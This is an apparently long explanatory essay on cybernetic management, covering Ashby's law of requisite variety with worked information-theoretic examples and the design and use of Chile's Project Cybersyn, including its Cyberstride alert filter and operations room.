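# What real-time cybernetic management projects reveal about algorithmically mediated control

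## Control, feedback and filtering

Real-time cybernetic management is the practice of steering a large organization from a centre that relies mainly on frequent reports, which computers select and condense before they arrive. Soviet planners proposed such a system for their whole economy in the 1960s. The United States ran two during the Vietnam War, and Chile built part of one between 1971 and 1973. Hospitals, police forces and warehouses now use performance dashboards that work similarly, and some firms have begun to oversee AI agents (AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) through similar screens. The Soviet and Chilean designers drew openly on cybernetics, a science of the 1940s and 1950s. Its best-known theorem quantifies how much a controller can achieve with a given amount of information.

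### Feedback, and two meanings of control

Feedback means using the measured result of an action to adjust the next action. For example, a house thermostat set to 20 degrees turns up the fuel when the room falls below 20 and cuts it off when the room rises above 20. The temperature stays near the setting even though the thermostat does not measure the weather or detect an open window. In *Cybernetics*, the 1948 book that named the field, Wiener called such feedback negative because the correction opposes what the system is already doing. He also warned that a badly designed thermostat can cause violent temperature swings in a house. Delay is a common cause. A furnace that responds to the temperature of an hour ago keeps heating a room that is already warm, then stays off while the room goes cold.

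Another of Wiener's examples is closer to management. A railway signalman pulls levers that move signals and switches far down the line, but a switch may have frozen, or snow may have bent a signal arm. Each one therefore has a telltale in the signal tower, an indicator that shows its actual position. Wiener compared this to the naval custom of repeating an order back to the officer who gave it, although the repetition shows only that the sailor heard the order, not that he carried it out. Most reports sent up an organization are stronger evidence than a repeated order but weaker than a telltale, because the people who did the work are the ones describing how it went.

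Wiener defined cybernetics as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned it into a general theory of regulation. Stafford Beer, who had run a research department at the British company United Steel, applied it to firms and later to the Chilean state. He used his viable system model, a five-level scheme of organization based on the human nervous system.

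Beer used "control" to mean self-regulation, a system's ability to adapt to internal and external changes and survive. In everyday speech the word means that one person commands and others obey, and critics who had this meaning in mind repeatedly accused him of designing top-down, authoritarian machinery.

The two meanings are less opposed than that quarrel suggests. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, distinguished the regulator, which holds an outcome steady, from the controller, who chooses the outcome. If the regulator is perfect, the controller can get any available outcome by naming it. A thermostat regulates a house's temperature by itself, but whoever sets the dial chooses that temperature. A network of self-regulating factories might therefore free its workers from the ministry, or it might serve the ministry better than any number of direct orders. Which happens depends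 largely on who sets the targets, which a wiring diagram does not show.

### Variety and Ashby's law

Ashby measured complexity by *variety*, the number of distinguishable states a system can be in. Variety depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms that can each point in eight directions has a variety of 64 when seen up close. From far away, an observer cannot tell one arm from the other, so the variety falls to 36. Filtering, or attenuation, is any such reduction in the variety that reaches a decision-maker. Organizations filter by selecting, averaging, scoring or summarizing.

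Because varieties multiply, it is convenient to measure them in bits, using base-2 logarithms. One yes/no distinction is 1 bit, eight possibilities are 3 bits, and a pack of 52 cards is 5.7 bits. If a farmer can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) and his wife can tell only their sex (1 bit), together they can sort chicks into 16 classes (4 bits).

The law of requisite variety comes out of a game. One player, D for disturbance, picks a row of a table. The other, R for regulator, sees which row it is and picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Here is Ashby's smallest table:

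| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | a | c |
| **2** | a | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | a |

If R wants the outcome *a*, it can win every time by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. Without column γ, R can no longer win against row 3.

Ashby then considered all tables in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so that one fixed response to two different disturbances always gives two different results. With *r* rows and *c* columns, R can hold a single outcome for at most *c* rows. After that R must reuse a column, and the reused column brings in a new outcome. Hence the number of different outcomes cannot fall below *r*/*c*. Nine disturbances against three responses leave at least three outcomes. In bits the division becomes a subtraction:

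V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is a theorem about tables, so no experiment could refute it, but a real organization may not match the table.

Many disturbances do not need their own response. A tortoise's shell, for example, protects it from bites and blows alike. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting a further quantity, usually written K, for variety that is absorbed without any change in the regulator's response. A popular version of the law omits K and requires a controller to have at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, by Heylighen and Joslyn, rejects that version and gives the example of a bacterium, which copes with a complicated environment although it can only raise or lower the rate of its random movements. Applying the law therefore depends heavily on how disturbances are counted. *What is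 a Systems Approach?* (2008) calls this the key assumption for any real-world use of the law, and *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity* (2022) builds it into the definitions by counting only those states of the environment that require distinct behaviour.

The law also gives only the minimum variety a regulator needs, and meeting that minimum does not guarantee control. A regulator with many responses may still lack the right ones. In another of Ashby's tables, R has four moves against five disturbances and cannot always secure the outcome *b*. Somebody must also have already decided which outcomes are acceptable, and Ashby took that goal as given throughout.

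For dashboards the assumption that matters most is that R knows what D did. Ashby gave a second proof of the law in the terms of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and there a response counts only so far as it depends on the disturbance:

H(E) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

H(E) is the uncertainty about the outcome, H(D) the uncertainty about the disturbance, and I(D;R) the information that the responses carry about the disturbance. If a manager issues a thousand different orders chosen at random, they carry no information about the disturbance, so I(D;R) is zero despite their variety. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) applies the same bound to AI agents, so a regulator can fail even when its decision rule and powers are adequate, because too little information reaches it.

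In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. Ten signallers send him intelligence, each transmitting 60 letters a minute for eight hours at 2 bits a letter, which gives him 576,000 bits against the enemy's 10 million. He can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, or 360,000 bits in total. He can therefore learn about and respond to only a small fraction of what the enemy might do.

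Ashby used the same reasoning to conclude that Hitler's control over Germany, in the sense of regulation, amounted to only one man-power. He called the claim exact and left it to be tested later. It is probably right about what one man could regulate in person, but little about his power follows from it, because a great many officials regulated for him towards targets that he set.

### A worked example: ten indices and one alarm

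Suppose a plant reports ten indices every day (output, fuel stocks, absences and seven others), each as low, normal or high. That makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible reports, or 10 × log₂ 3 ≈ 15.8 bits. This is a maximum, reached only if the indices vary independently. If two always moved together, one would be redundant and the count would drop to 3^9 = 19,683.

A simple filter between the plant and the ministry would be a single light that comes on when any index leaves its normal value. Because the light has only two states, it carries at most 1 bit a day, and only if it is on about half the time. If it comes on one day in a hundred, it carries about 0.08 bits a day on average. When the light is off, the ministry knows the exact value of all ten indices, but when it is on, the ministry has ruled out only one of the 59,049 possible reports.

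With the light alone, the ministry can decide whether to leave the plant in peace or to intervene in some standard way, for instance by sending an inspector or asking for the full report. It cannot decide what to send. A fuel shortage and a glut of unsold goods produce the same light. If every one of the 59,049 states needed its own remedy, a ministry that went by the light could use two remedies at most, and by Ashby's law at least 14.8 of the 15.8 bits of disturbance would come through into the results. Milder filters lie in between:

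| What reaches the ministry | Possible messages | Bits, at most | What the ministry can decide from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten indices at three levels | 59,049 | 15.8 | Which remedy to send, and in which direction |
| Ten lights, each normal or not | 1,024 | 10 | Which department to ask, but not whether to add or cut |
| The number of abnormal indices | 11 | 3.5 | Which of several plants looks worst, but not why |
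| One light | 2 | 1 | Whether to look |

Whether one light is a bad filter depends on the ministry's job. If the plant's own manager reads all ten indices and deals with ordinary trouble, the ministry needs only 1 bit to decide whether to step in. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) makes the general point that limited information can still be useful once one recognizes that it applies to a particular scale of action. But the light must then distinguish ordinary trouble from trouble that needs the ministry. If each index is normal on nine days out of ten, independently of the others, all ten are normal on only 35 per cent of days, so a light that responds to any deviation is on about two days in three. Someone must set a higher threshold, and doing so determines in advance which troubles will not be reported to the ministry.

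The ministry can recover some of the information the filter removed by asking a follow-up question or by keeping a record of past signals. Ashby showed that an observer who cannot see part of a system can sometimes predict the system's behavior from its past. For example, if a light comes on every Monday, the cause may be something that happens on Mondays. But once a filter has turned two states into the same signal, no processing of that signal alone can tell them apart.

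The wording of a report does not show how much information it carries. Ashby imagined two prisoners of war whose wives each receive the message "I am well". One prisoner was allowed to say instead that he was slightly ill or seriously ill. The other was allowed only the one message, so his wife learns that he is alive but nothing about his health. A plant manager who cannot safely report anything except "normal" is in the second prisoner's position. A manager who has learned to game the index, improving the number without improving the plant, is in the same position by choice.

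### Real time

A report arrives in real time if action on it can still change the outcome. People must be able to measure, transmit, decide and act before the problem does its damage. Monthly figures are therefore real time for the growth of a forest, while even hourly figures are far too slow for a boiler that is about to burst. In Ashby's basic game, the regulator R finishes its move before the table yields an outcome, as a mouse must reach its hole before the cat's claws arrive. Where R is too slow, one remedy is a faster channel, such as Ashby's example of the cable that lets a port prepare for a ship with a perishable cargo.

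A thermostat cannot respond to a cold draught until the room has begun to cool, and the more steadily it holds the temperature, the less information it receives about what is disturbing the room. Ashby concluded that regulation by error can never be perfect. It works when problems develop gradually, so that small, survivable errors give warning of large ones. Most management dashboards regulate by error, since they show a fall in output only after it has started. They can help with a slow leak in fuel stocks, but are of little use against a strike that stops every truck on the same morning, because no small error comes first. Stored information is also of limited help against such events, and Pickering, in *Science of the Unknowable*, treats the need to deal with the unknown as it happens as basic to cybernetic thinking.

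### Four choices in any dashboard

A dashboard displays selected indicators so that people can monitor an organization they do not observe directly. Whoever builds one has to choose what to measure, what to pass upward, who sees it and who may act on it.

The choice of measurements limits every later stage of control. If accidents are not among the plant's ten indices, the ministry receives no information about them, however good the rest of the system is. The decision about what to pass upward is often hidden in technical settings. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* describes how operations researchers in Chile had to study every nationalized enterprise to work out which production indicators the software should monitor and what range of values was acceptable for each. Those ranges determined which events would look like problems in Santiago.

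The other two choices, who sees the figures and who may act on them, are not visible in the figures and have more to do with power. If workers at the plant see the same screen as the ministry, they can dispute a wrong number before anyone acts on it. Beer seems to have understood this, since Medina reports that he wanted workers to have access to the operations room and to draw up the models of their own factories. Authority to act is a separate choice, because two organizations with identical screens can give it to different people. Ashby distinguished limits on sensing, such as rain on a driver's windscreen, from limits on acting, such as a stuck rudder. A better dashboard improves sensing, but it does not help a manager who has no trucks to send.

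### The early systems and the evidence on them

OGAS was a Soviet plan to join computing centres in factories, regions and ministries into one network for running the economy. The computer scientist Viktor Glushkov led it from the early 1960s. The Soviet leadership never funded the whole plan, and ministries built their own separate systems. The evidence consists of ministry and party papers, proposals and memoirs, so it can show why officials resisted the network but not how well it would have worked.

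The Hamlet Evaluation System began in 1967, when American advisers in South Vietnam started reporting monthly on security and development in thousands of hamlets. A computer turned the reports into letter grades, which officials in Saigon and Washington read as a measure of the war's progress. Many of the data files survive, and researchers can still recompute the scores and compare them with other records.

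The Vietnam sensor network, best known by the code name Igloo White, used acoustic and seismic sensors that aircraft dropped along North Vietnamese supply routes through Laos. Computers at a base in Thailand interpreted the signals and helped direct air strikes against trucks. Researchers can check the surviving air force histories and tallies of destroyed trucks against intelligence estimates from outside the reporting chain.

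Cybersyn connected Chile's nationalized industries by telex to a mainframe computer in Santiago, where software checked production figures for significant changes. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before its builders had finished it. Much of the testimony comes from those builders. Medina's *Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (2014) draws on interviews with participants, and lists Beer's chapters on the project and articles by members of his team, nearly all of them in publications about science and technology. These sources document the designers' intentions better than the system's effects on the factories.

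## The design of Project Cybersyn and its data filter

By the end of 1971 the Chilean state had taken over more than 150 enterprises, including twelve of the country's twenty largest companies. It put them under CORFO, a development agency with no experience of managing major industries. Fernando Flores, a young engineer who headed CORFO's technical side, had read Stafford Beer's work on management and invited him to Santiago. *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015) describes the system they planned. It was to include a telex network, software that checked production figures, a purpose-built room where officials would discuss problems that nobody lower down had solved, and a simulator to help them look ahead.

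Beer had worked on parts of this for almost twenty years. *The Cybernetic Brain* (Pickering, 2010) traces the work to a steel company in Sheffield, where in 1953 and 1954 Beer devised statistical indices of productivity to forecast how long each operation would take. By 1960 he was comparing the fully automatic factory to a dog whose spinal cord has been disconnected from its higher brain. The factory would still have working reflexes, but a sudden change in the market would kill it. Beer wanted to supply the missing brain, and the viable system model was his general plan for one.

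### One mill inside one industry

The model describes any organization that can survive on its own in terms of five functions, which Beer numbered. Vehlken (2022), in *Operative communication*, explains them with the workshops of a factory. In an imaginary cotton mill, the same five functions appear twice, once inside the mill and once in the textile industry that contains it:

| Function | In the mill | In the textile industry |
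|---|---|---|
| System One: the work itself | Spinning and weaving shops | The mills |
| System Two: settling clashes | A timetable for sharing yarn between shops | A scheme for sharing raw cotton between mills |
| System Three: running the whole from day to day | The general manager, with purchasing, finance and staffing | The committee that manages the industry |
| System Four: watching the outside world and the future | Staff who study new looms and new customers | Planners who forecast demand and imports |
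| System Five: policy | The mill's governing council | The officials who set the industry's goals |

The whole mill is one System One unit of the industry, and the industry is one unit of the national economy. Beer held that this pattern extended from the single worker up to the state.

According to *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina's 2011 history of the project, the lower three functions handle daily operations and pass up only the most important information, which leaves the upper two free for larger questions. The spinning shop deals with broken threads, the mill's manager hears only about problems the shop cannot handle, and the industry committee hears only about those the mill cannot handle. Beer also wanted neighbouring units to adjust to each other directly, so that when spinning slows down, the weavers can reschedule without waiting for an order. By Ashby's law, no ministry could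 match the variety of every workshop in Chile, so each level had to absorb most of its own variety.

The model was hard to apply to real plants. Espejo (2022), who directed the project, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* that Beer's book left unclear whether a finance department was a System One unit with a claim to autonomy or only a service to the production units. It also left unclear whether quality control belonged to System One, Three or Four. The team asked Beer when it could and otherwise decided for itself. Because the model was general enough to describe a worker, a mill or a state, it left much to the judgment of the people applying it, and in Chile their choices also determined which activities would manage themselves and which would report.

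### From the shop floor to the mainframe

An engineer began by visiting the plant and drawing a quantified flowchart, a diagram of the production process with an amount on every connection. In the mill, it might show 10 tonnes of cotton a day going into spinning, which could handle 12, and then into weaving, which could handle only 10. Weaving would then be the bottleneck, and even a small loss of loom time would cut the mill's output at once, while spinning had slack. An engineer who could report only a few figures would therefore choose loom output before spindle speed.

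The ten to twelve indices that the factory would report each day came from the flowchart. According to Medina, these typically included raw materials, energy and the percentage of workers present, which the designers used as a measure of worker satisfaction. Espejo, who took part in the project, recalls that the engineers agreed on the indicators with managers and workers, but his account does not show how much say the workers had.

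Beer built his performance indices from three quantities. Actuality is what a unit produces now. Capability is what it could produce now with the resources it has. Potentiality is what it could produce if someone developed those resources and removed the constraints on them. Dividing one by another gives:

productivity = actuality ÷ capability

latency = capability ÷ potentiality

performance = actuality ÷ potentiality = productivity × latency

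A weaving shop makes 60 bolts of cloth a day, could make 80, and might make 100 with new looms. Its productivity is 0.75 (60/80), its latency is 0.80 (80/100) and its performance is 0.60 (60/100). Because these ratios have no units, an official can compare cloth with cement. But the 80 (capability) and the 100 (potentiality) are estimates, and only the 60 (actuality) is a count. If the manager puts capability at 65 bolts instead of 80, productivity rises to 0.92 without any more cloth. Medina's history does not discuss misreporting, so it is unclear whether the designers had thought about it.

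Factory staff typed the day's figures into a telex machine, a kind of typewriter that sends text over a telephone-like network. The message went to CORFO and from there to the state computer company, ECOM. Chile had about 50 computers, most of them outdated, and the project could use one mainframe. The designers therefore invested in a network of several hundred telex machines and kept the messages short. At ten to twelve indices each, 150 enterprises would have sent 1,500 to 1,800 numbers a day, manageable for a 1970s mainframe but too many for a committee to read.

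### How Cyberstride could tell a blip from a step

A program called Cyberstride read those numbers. Put simply, it compared each index with a range of acceptable values and raised an alert when the index fell outside. A plain range check treats one odd reading like a lasting collapse, and it misses a steady decline until the index leaves the range. For example, if the mill's output index has a normal range of 85 to 115, starts at 100 and loses 2 points a day, it leaves the range on the eighth day. But if the ordinary day-to-day scatter is about 2 points, the fourth day's reading of 92 is already four times that scatter below the old level, and a good statistician would have noticed the decline by then.

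Cyberstride was meant to do the statistician's job. Medina traces its method to Harrison and Stevens's 1971 paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Short-term Forecasting*. They observed that conventional forecasts often failed when a series changed its level or slope or produced a transient, a one-off blip. They modelled these events explicitly and used each new reading to calculate the probability of each.

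Leonard, in *A Bayesian Approach to Markovian Models for Normal and Poisson Data*, uses the simplest model of this family, in which a reading is an underlying level plus noise and the level is yesterday's level plus a random shock. With a slope added, there are three equations:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ = μₜ₋₁ + βₜ + γₜ

βₜ = βₜ₋₁ + δₜ

Here yₜ is the reading on day t, μₜ is the level underneath it and βₜ is the slope, the amount by which the level moves each day. The other three terms are random. The noise ε affects one day's reading only, γ is a jump in the level, and δ is a change in the slope. On an ordinary day all of them are small, and the four hypotheses differ in which one is large:

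| Hypothesis | Large term | What the index does |
|---|---|---|
| No change | None | Keeps to its old path |
| Blip | ε | Departs for one day and returns |
| Step | γ | Moves to a new level and stays there |
| Slope change | δ | Moves further away every day |

After each reading the program revises the probability of each hypothesis h by Bayes's rule:

P(h | y) = P(h) × p(y | h) ÷ the sum of the same product over all four hypotheses

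P(h) is the probability before the reading, and p(y | h) measures how well the hypothesis predicted it.

Take the mill's output index again, and suppose that the program is sure the level was 100 yesterday, with no slope. Noise has a standard deviation of 2 points. The prior probability is 97 per cent for no change and 1 per cent for each of the three events. Under a blip or a step, the first reading has a standard deviation of 20 points around 100. A slope change has a standard deviation of 6 points a day. (These settings are illustrative, not Cyberstride's own.)

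On Monday the mill reports 80. If nothing had changed, that reading would be ten standard deviations from the level, so the no-change hypothesis drops out. For both the blip and the step, p(y | h) is 0.0121. For the slope change it is 0.0004, because a bend that sharp would be unusual. Multiplying each by its prior of 0.01 and dividing by the total gives the blip and the step a probability of 49 per cent each and the slope change 2 per cent. Monday's figure alone cannot distinguish a blip, such as a broken loom motor that has already been replaced, from a step, such as a fire that destroyed a fifth of the looms, because both predict the same spread of first readings.

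They predict different Tuesdays. After a blip the index should be back near 100, give or take 2. After a step it should stay near 80, give or take 3, and after a slope change it should fall to about 64, give or take 4. The program's verdict on what happened on Monday then depends on Tuesday's figure:

| What happened on Monday | After Monday's 80 | If Tuesday is 99 | If Tuesday is 81 | If Tuesday is 62 |
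|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blip | 49.1% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Step | 49.1% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 8.6% |
| Slope change | 1.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 89.3% |

The Tuesday columns also allow for a second event on Tuesday itself. A reading of 62 therefore leaves some doubt, because either one decline or two separate misfortunes could produce it. Four hypotheses on each of two days make sixteen combinations, and a month of daily readings would make more than a billion billion, so a working program has to merge combinations as it goes.

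The method does what a range check cannot, but it needs at least one more report. Espejo says that the figures took a few days to travel through the system, which the team called "almost real time". During that lag, a manager who has seen the burnt looms has information that the mainframe has not yet received.

The exception reports also left out much of the method's output. Harrison and Stevens emphasized that their system produced whole distributions of level and slope, which a decision-maker could weigh. Their more general 1976 version made the forecaster a formal part of the system, so that human knowledge could correct the statistics. With that version, a mill manager who planned to stop a fifth of the looms for repairs on Monday could have entered this in advance, whereas the daily list of ten or twelve numbers had no obvious place for it.

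### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose the program watches 1,000 indices, one of which develops a real fault each day, and that it catches 90 per cent of real faults and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy indices. On an average day that gives 0.9 real alerts and 999 × 0.01 = 9.99 false ones, so about one alert in twelve (0.9 ÷ 10.89) is real.

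Some improvements help much more than others:

| Detector | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.90 | 9.99 | 8% |
| Catches every real fault | 1.00 | 9.99 | 9% |
| Flags 0.1% of healthy indices instead of 1% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 47% |
| Waits for an alert on two days running | 0.81 | 0.10 | 89% |

The last row is based on the assumptions that errors are independent from one day to the next and that real faults last at least two days. If so, waiting a day removes 99 per cent of the false alarms but loses a tenth of the real alerts. Waiting for Tuesday's figure to tell a blip from a lasting change involves the same trade-off.

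If the 1,000 indices belong to 100 plants, each plant gets a false alert about every ten days and has a real fault about every hundred days. A busy manager would soon stop reading the alerts closely.

Nobody knows what Cyberstride's real rates were. Medina points out that the coup came before the program's creators had much chance to check whether their statistical algorithms were correct. The equations show which kinds of change the program could distinguish, but measuring its accuracy on Chilean cotton or cement would require comparing its alerts with what had happened in the plants.

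### From the factory to the operations room

Cybersyn was designed to send an alert first to the manager of the enterprise. The government could step in only if the enterprise had not solved the problem within a set period. If time ran out, the alert moved up to the sector (textiles, for example), then to the branch (a group of sectors), and finally to the officials responsible for the whole economy. Beer called these escalated alerts algedonic signals, from the Greek words for pain and pleasure, because they were meant to get the attention of higher levels as pain does in the body.

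The waiting period gave the factory room to run its own affairs and acted as a second filter, since most blips and false alarms would disappear before the time was up. But it also delayed the response to serious problems. If each of the three levels had three days, a problem that none of them could solve would reach the top after nine days. That may be tolerable for a dye shortage that develops slowly, but not for a truck strike like the one of October 1972.

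An alert that passed the filter reached the operations room as a strip of acrylic tape. Medina, in a 2024 essay on the room's design, explains that a staff member behind the wall attached the strip by hand to one of two panels. It showed the name of the enterprise, the abnormal index and an arrow for up or down. Enterprise-level problems went in a green block, sector-level problems in a yellow block and branch-level problems in a red block, and lamps beside the blocks showed how serious each problem was. With 1,000 indices and two directions, there are 2,000 possible strips, so each one carries at most 11 bits of information. Officials could see from a strip which enterprise was in trouble and whether to expect a shortage or a glut, but they would have to ask somebody for the cause.

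The room was hexagonal, with seven fibreglass chairs in a circle. An odd number prevented tied votes, and seven was the psychologist George Miller's estimate of how many channels of information a person can handle. Buttons in the armrests replaced a keyboard so that workers who could not type, and senior officials whose secretaries typed for them, could use the screens.

The main display, called Datafeed, had one large screen for a menu and three smaller ones for data. Slide projectors produced the images, though the display looked like a bank of computer monitors. According to Vehlken, each data screen had five projectors behind it, each holding 80 slides, for a total of 1,200. Designers drew every chart on cardboard, coloured it in and photographed it. When a figure changed, they had to redraw the chart, so most of what officials saw could not have been in real time, however fast the telex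 was.

The flow diagrams also acted as a filter. At Beer's request, they used lines of only three widths. A thin line stood for up to 10 per cent of a material, a medium line for 10 to 50 per cent and a thick line for more. Officials could read these diagrams at a glance, but the line would have stayed the same if a flow grew from 11 to 49 per cent and doubled in width if it then rose to 51.

Espejo later criticized the room as one-sided. In a passage Vehlken quotes, he says the team had built a technology for conversation without designing the conversations, and had no method for including people meaningfully once they were in the chairs. Vehlken also cites the critic Karen Benezra, who argues that the room preserved a hierarchy between those who think and those who work with their hands. Espejo's point seems stronger, because the plans describe in great detail how information would reach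 the room but barely describe how decisions would be sent out from it.

### The simulator and the public's meters

Cyberstride could look ahead only by extending a trend. For longer questions the team began an economic simulator called CHECO, using DYNAMO, a programming system from Jay Forrester's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A DYNAMO model consists of stocks and of flows that fill or drain them, and it moves forward one step at a time:

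stock next month = stock this month + inflow − outflow

If a country holds 100 units of foreign currency, earns 20 a month from exports and spends 25 on imports, its reserve lasts 20 months. If the government then cuts imports to save currency, factories may run short of spare parts, exports may fall and the reserve may run out sooner. Because loops like this are hard to follow in one's head, the designers wanted officials to try policies on a computer first.

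The simulator was meant to forecast ten years ahead. Vehlken reports that the data from the telex network were too fragmentary to feed into it, and they were probably also the wrong kind of data. Ten daily indices from a cotton mill provide little information about wages, prices or the money supply. In the room, officials could rearrange magnets on a metal board to try out different links between parts of the economy, but somebody had to make the same change in the program before it affected a forecast.

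One wall of the room stayed empty, as Beer had reserved it for a meter of public feeling, part of a separate proposal called Project Cyberfolk. Citizens would use dials called algedonic meters to show how pleased or displeased they were while following a political discussion broadcast from the room. The combined reading would appear on the wall and be shown to the public. Beer preferred this to asking people questions over the air, which he thought would oversimplify the issues and encourage demagogues. Vehlken describes the scheme as never getting past the concept stage, though the team did build a handful of prototype meters.

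The combined meter would have filtered out even more information than a warning light. If half the audience turned their dials fully up and the other half fully down, the needle would rest in the middle, as it would if nobody cared. The meter would also have given displeased citizens no way to say what was wrong.

### Did sparse data protect the factories?

Medina answers critics who saw Cybersyn as a machine for central control by pointing out how little data it collected. The government received only ten to twelve numbers a day from a factory and could not see most of what went on there, so workers could have taken part in management without officials watching them. She contrasts this with the Soviet approach to economic cybernetics, which sent large amounts of factory data to a hierarchy of computer centres. Cybersyn's required wait before intervention further protected workers' privacy.

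This argument has some merit, because an official who knows only that loom output is low cannot competently tell the weavers how to arrange their shifts. A government that wanted to control its factories in detail would have designed a different system. But an official can still punish a manager for a number without understanding it, and a few prominent indices are enough for that.

The philosopher Werner Ulrich made a different objection in 1981. According to Medina's summary, he argued that the system limited the idea of worker participation, benefited the state more than the workers, and equated important information with what computers could identify. The attendance index, which stood in for satisfaction because clerks could count attendance, fits the last criticism well. If 95 per cent of a mill's workers turn up, they may be happy, but they may equally be afraid of dismissal or organizing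 a protest for which they all need to be present.

Medina and Ulrich can both be right, because a filter can protect a factory's privacy and still deny its workers a hearing. A ministry that receives only ten numbers from a mill can't easily meddle in it, but nor can the mill's workers easily tell the ministry that the dust is damaging their lungs. If workers had built the factory models, as Beer wanted, dust might have been one of the indices. Medina sees a danger in that remedy, because once workers had put their knowledge into software, a later government could use it without them.

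Much therefore depends on who is in power. Thomas, a management scholar at Newcastle Business School, defends the viable system model against the charge that it is hostile to freedom, partly by arguing that the leaders who applied it in Chile were not enemies of freedom or democracy. Even if he is right about Allende's government, that argument does not apply to whoever might have inherited the system.

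The protection was also weaker in practice than in design. Data were sparse largely because people had to type them and there was only one mainframe, and a richer government could have removed both limits without changing any rule. The waiting period depended instead on staff following the procedure. Medina found that they sent alerts to the affected enterprise, CORFO's telex room and Espejo's office at the same time. She writes that ending the factory's head start might have required only "having someone from the telex room walk down the hall".

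## Cybersyn in use, from archives and participants

Beer's first plan, which Gómez-Venegas quotes in *Frictions* (2023), was for a system that would begin to help with actual decisions by 1 March 1972. Cyberstride, the program that checked the factories' figures, produced its first printout on 21 March, and Beer telexed a colleague in England that it really worked. The printout came from a trial version by the consulting firm Arthur Andersen in London, and Chilean engineers still had to write the permanent one.

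The parts of Cybersyn advanced at very different speeds. Medina found that the telex network was the only part Allende's government used regularly. The team completed a prototype of the operations room at the end of December 1972, but it could do little, and officials never worked from it. The economic simulator remained experimental.

Most of this record comes from Medina's research. Her book draws on more than 50 interviews and the personal files of four people, according to Arsenal for Democracy's *Project Cybersyn in Allende's Chile* (2021). An earlier article of hers lists eleven interviewees, nearly all designers, engineers and officials. One had managed a factory, but none had worked on a shop floor.

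### What "connected" meant

In May 1973 Allende told Congress that 26.7 per cent of the nationalized enterprises, which earned half of the sector's revenue, had joined the system to some degree. Medina puts that at more than 100 enterprises. That would mean the sector had at least 375 enterprises, up from just over 150 at the end of 1971, so the number to connect grew while the engineers worked. They had evidently begun with the big firms, since the average enterprise inside the system earned about 2.7 times as much as the average one outside it.

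"To some degree" could describe very different levels of connection. A fully connected factory needed a telex machine, an engineer's model of its production, someone to send the figures every day and a manager who used what came back. The 26.7 per cent does not separate factories that had all of these from factories that had only the telex machine. Modelling took longer than installing the machines. The team's 102-page modelling manual, by the engineer Humberto Gabella, was not ready until March 1973, though by then he could draw examples from companies the team had already modelled. Since the 26.7 per cent also comes from a president defending his record, it is safest to read it as an upper limit on the share of enterprises that used the system as designed.

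Medina writes that the team found 400 telex machines in storage, while Americas Quarterly gives 500. The magazine also dates Beer's arrival to November 1972, a year late, so Medina's number is probably more reliable. Neither number shows how many factories had a machine. Some confusion about the computer arises because the project used two. It started on an IBM 360/50 and moved to a Burroughs 3500, which was in less demand, when the wait for processing on the IBM passed 48 hours.

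Medina wrote in her earlier article that the engineers chose about five critical variables for each factory, but in later work she put the number at ten to twelve. Five indices at three levels each can carry at most 7.9 bits, half the maximum for ten, so the government may have seen even less of each factory than the usual description suggests.

### The October strike

In October 1972 a truck owners' association with 40,000 members went on strike to prevent the government from creating a state trucking body alongside theirs. They refused to carry food, fuel or raw materials and blocked roads, sometimes violently. Other business associations then locked out their own workers and customers. Opponents of the government hoarded or destroyed consumer goods, which were already scarce, and the United States gave the strikers substantial financial support.

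Flores proposed a command centre in the presidential palace for about 35 people, including the president, the cabinet, the leaders of the governing parties and representatives of the national labour federation. Below it, specialized centres would each handle one field, such as transport, health, banking or industry. The centres communicated by telex, often on machines that the Cybersyn team had already installed, and a secret telephone network of 84 numbers connected the most important people. CORFO's telex room became the centre for industry, with 20 machines running at once. In *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*, Medina gives Beer's estimate that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Her earlier article cites an interview with Flores for the same number.

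Espejo recalled that when an enterprise reported a fuel shortage, the staff passed the message to enterprises that could help. Committees for each industry asked one factory to send materials or vehicles to another, and the network carried news of which roads were still open. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks to counter the effects of a strike by 40,000 truckers.

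That is one truck for every 200 strikers. Even if good dispatching had tripled the loads each truck delivered, the 200 trucks would have done the work of 600, or 1.5 per cent of a fleet of 40,000. The telex could help officials decide which loads were most urgent, but it could not make up for the missing trucks. Silva was also recalling the number almost 31 years later.

Workers did much to keep the country supplied. They retooled machines, defended factories against paramilitary attacks, set up neighbourhood networks to distribute goods and, with other groups, seized private firms that had stopped producing.

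The strike ended on 2 November with a political settlement, in which Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet, including General Carlos Prats as minister of the interior. People inside and outside the Cybersyn team agreed that the network had helped the government survive until then. It probably gave the government more time and a better bargaining position. But a computer system did not break the strike, since the government had to make concessions and the computer was hardly involved.

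Flores believed that his part in the crisis was why Allende made him minister of economy. A few days after the strike, another team member, Herman Schwember, wrote that the team's real power and influence had grown beyond anything they had imagined.

### The telex and the filter

The telex network was the part of Cybersyn that helped during the October strike. The strike centres worked with messages that one person wrote and another read, and in Medina's account Cyberstride's statistics played no role in the coordination. A sender could write that a certain factory would run out of diesel on Thursday and needed a truck from Valparaíso, whereas a Cyberstride alert could show only that the factory's fuel index had left its expected path. In Ashby's terms, the telex helped because it let more variety through to people who could act on it, while Cyberstride was meant to reduce the variety that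 reached them.

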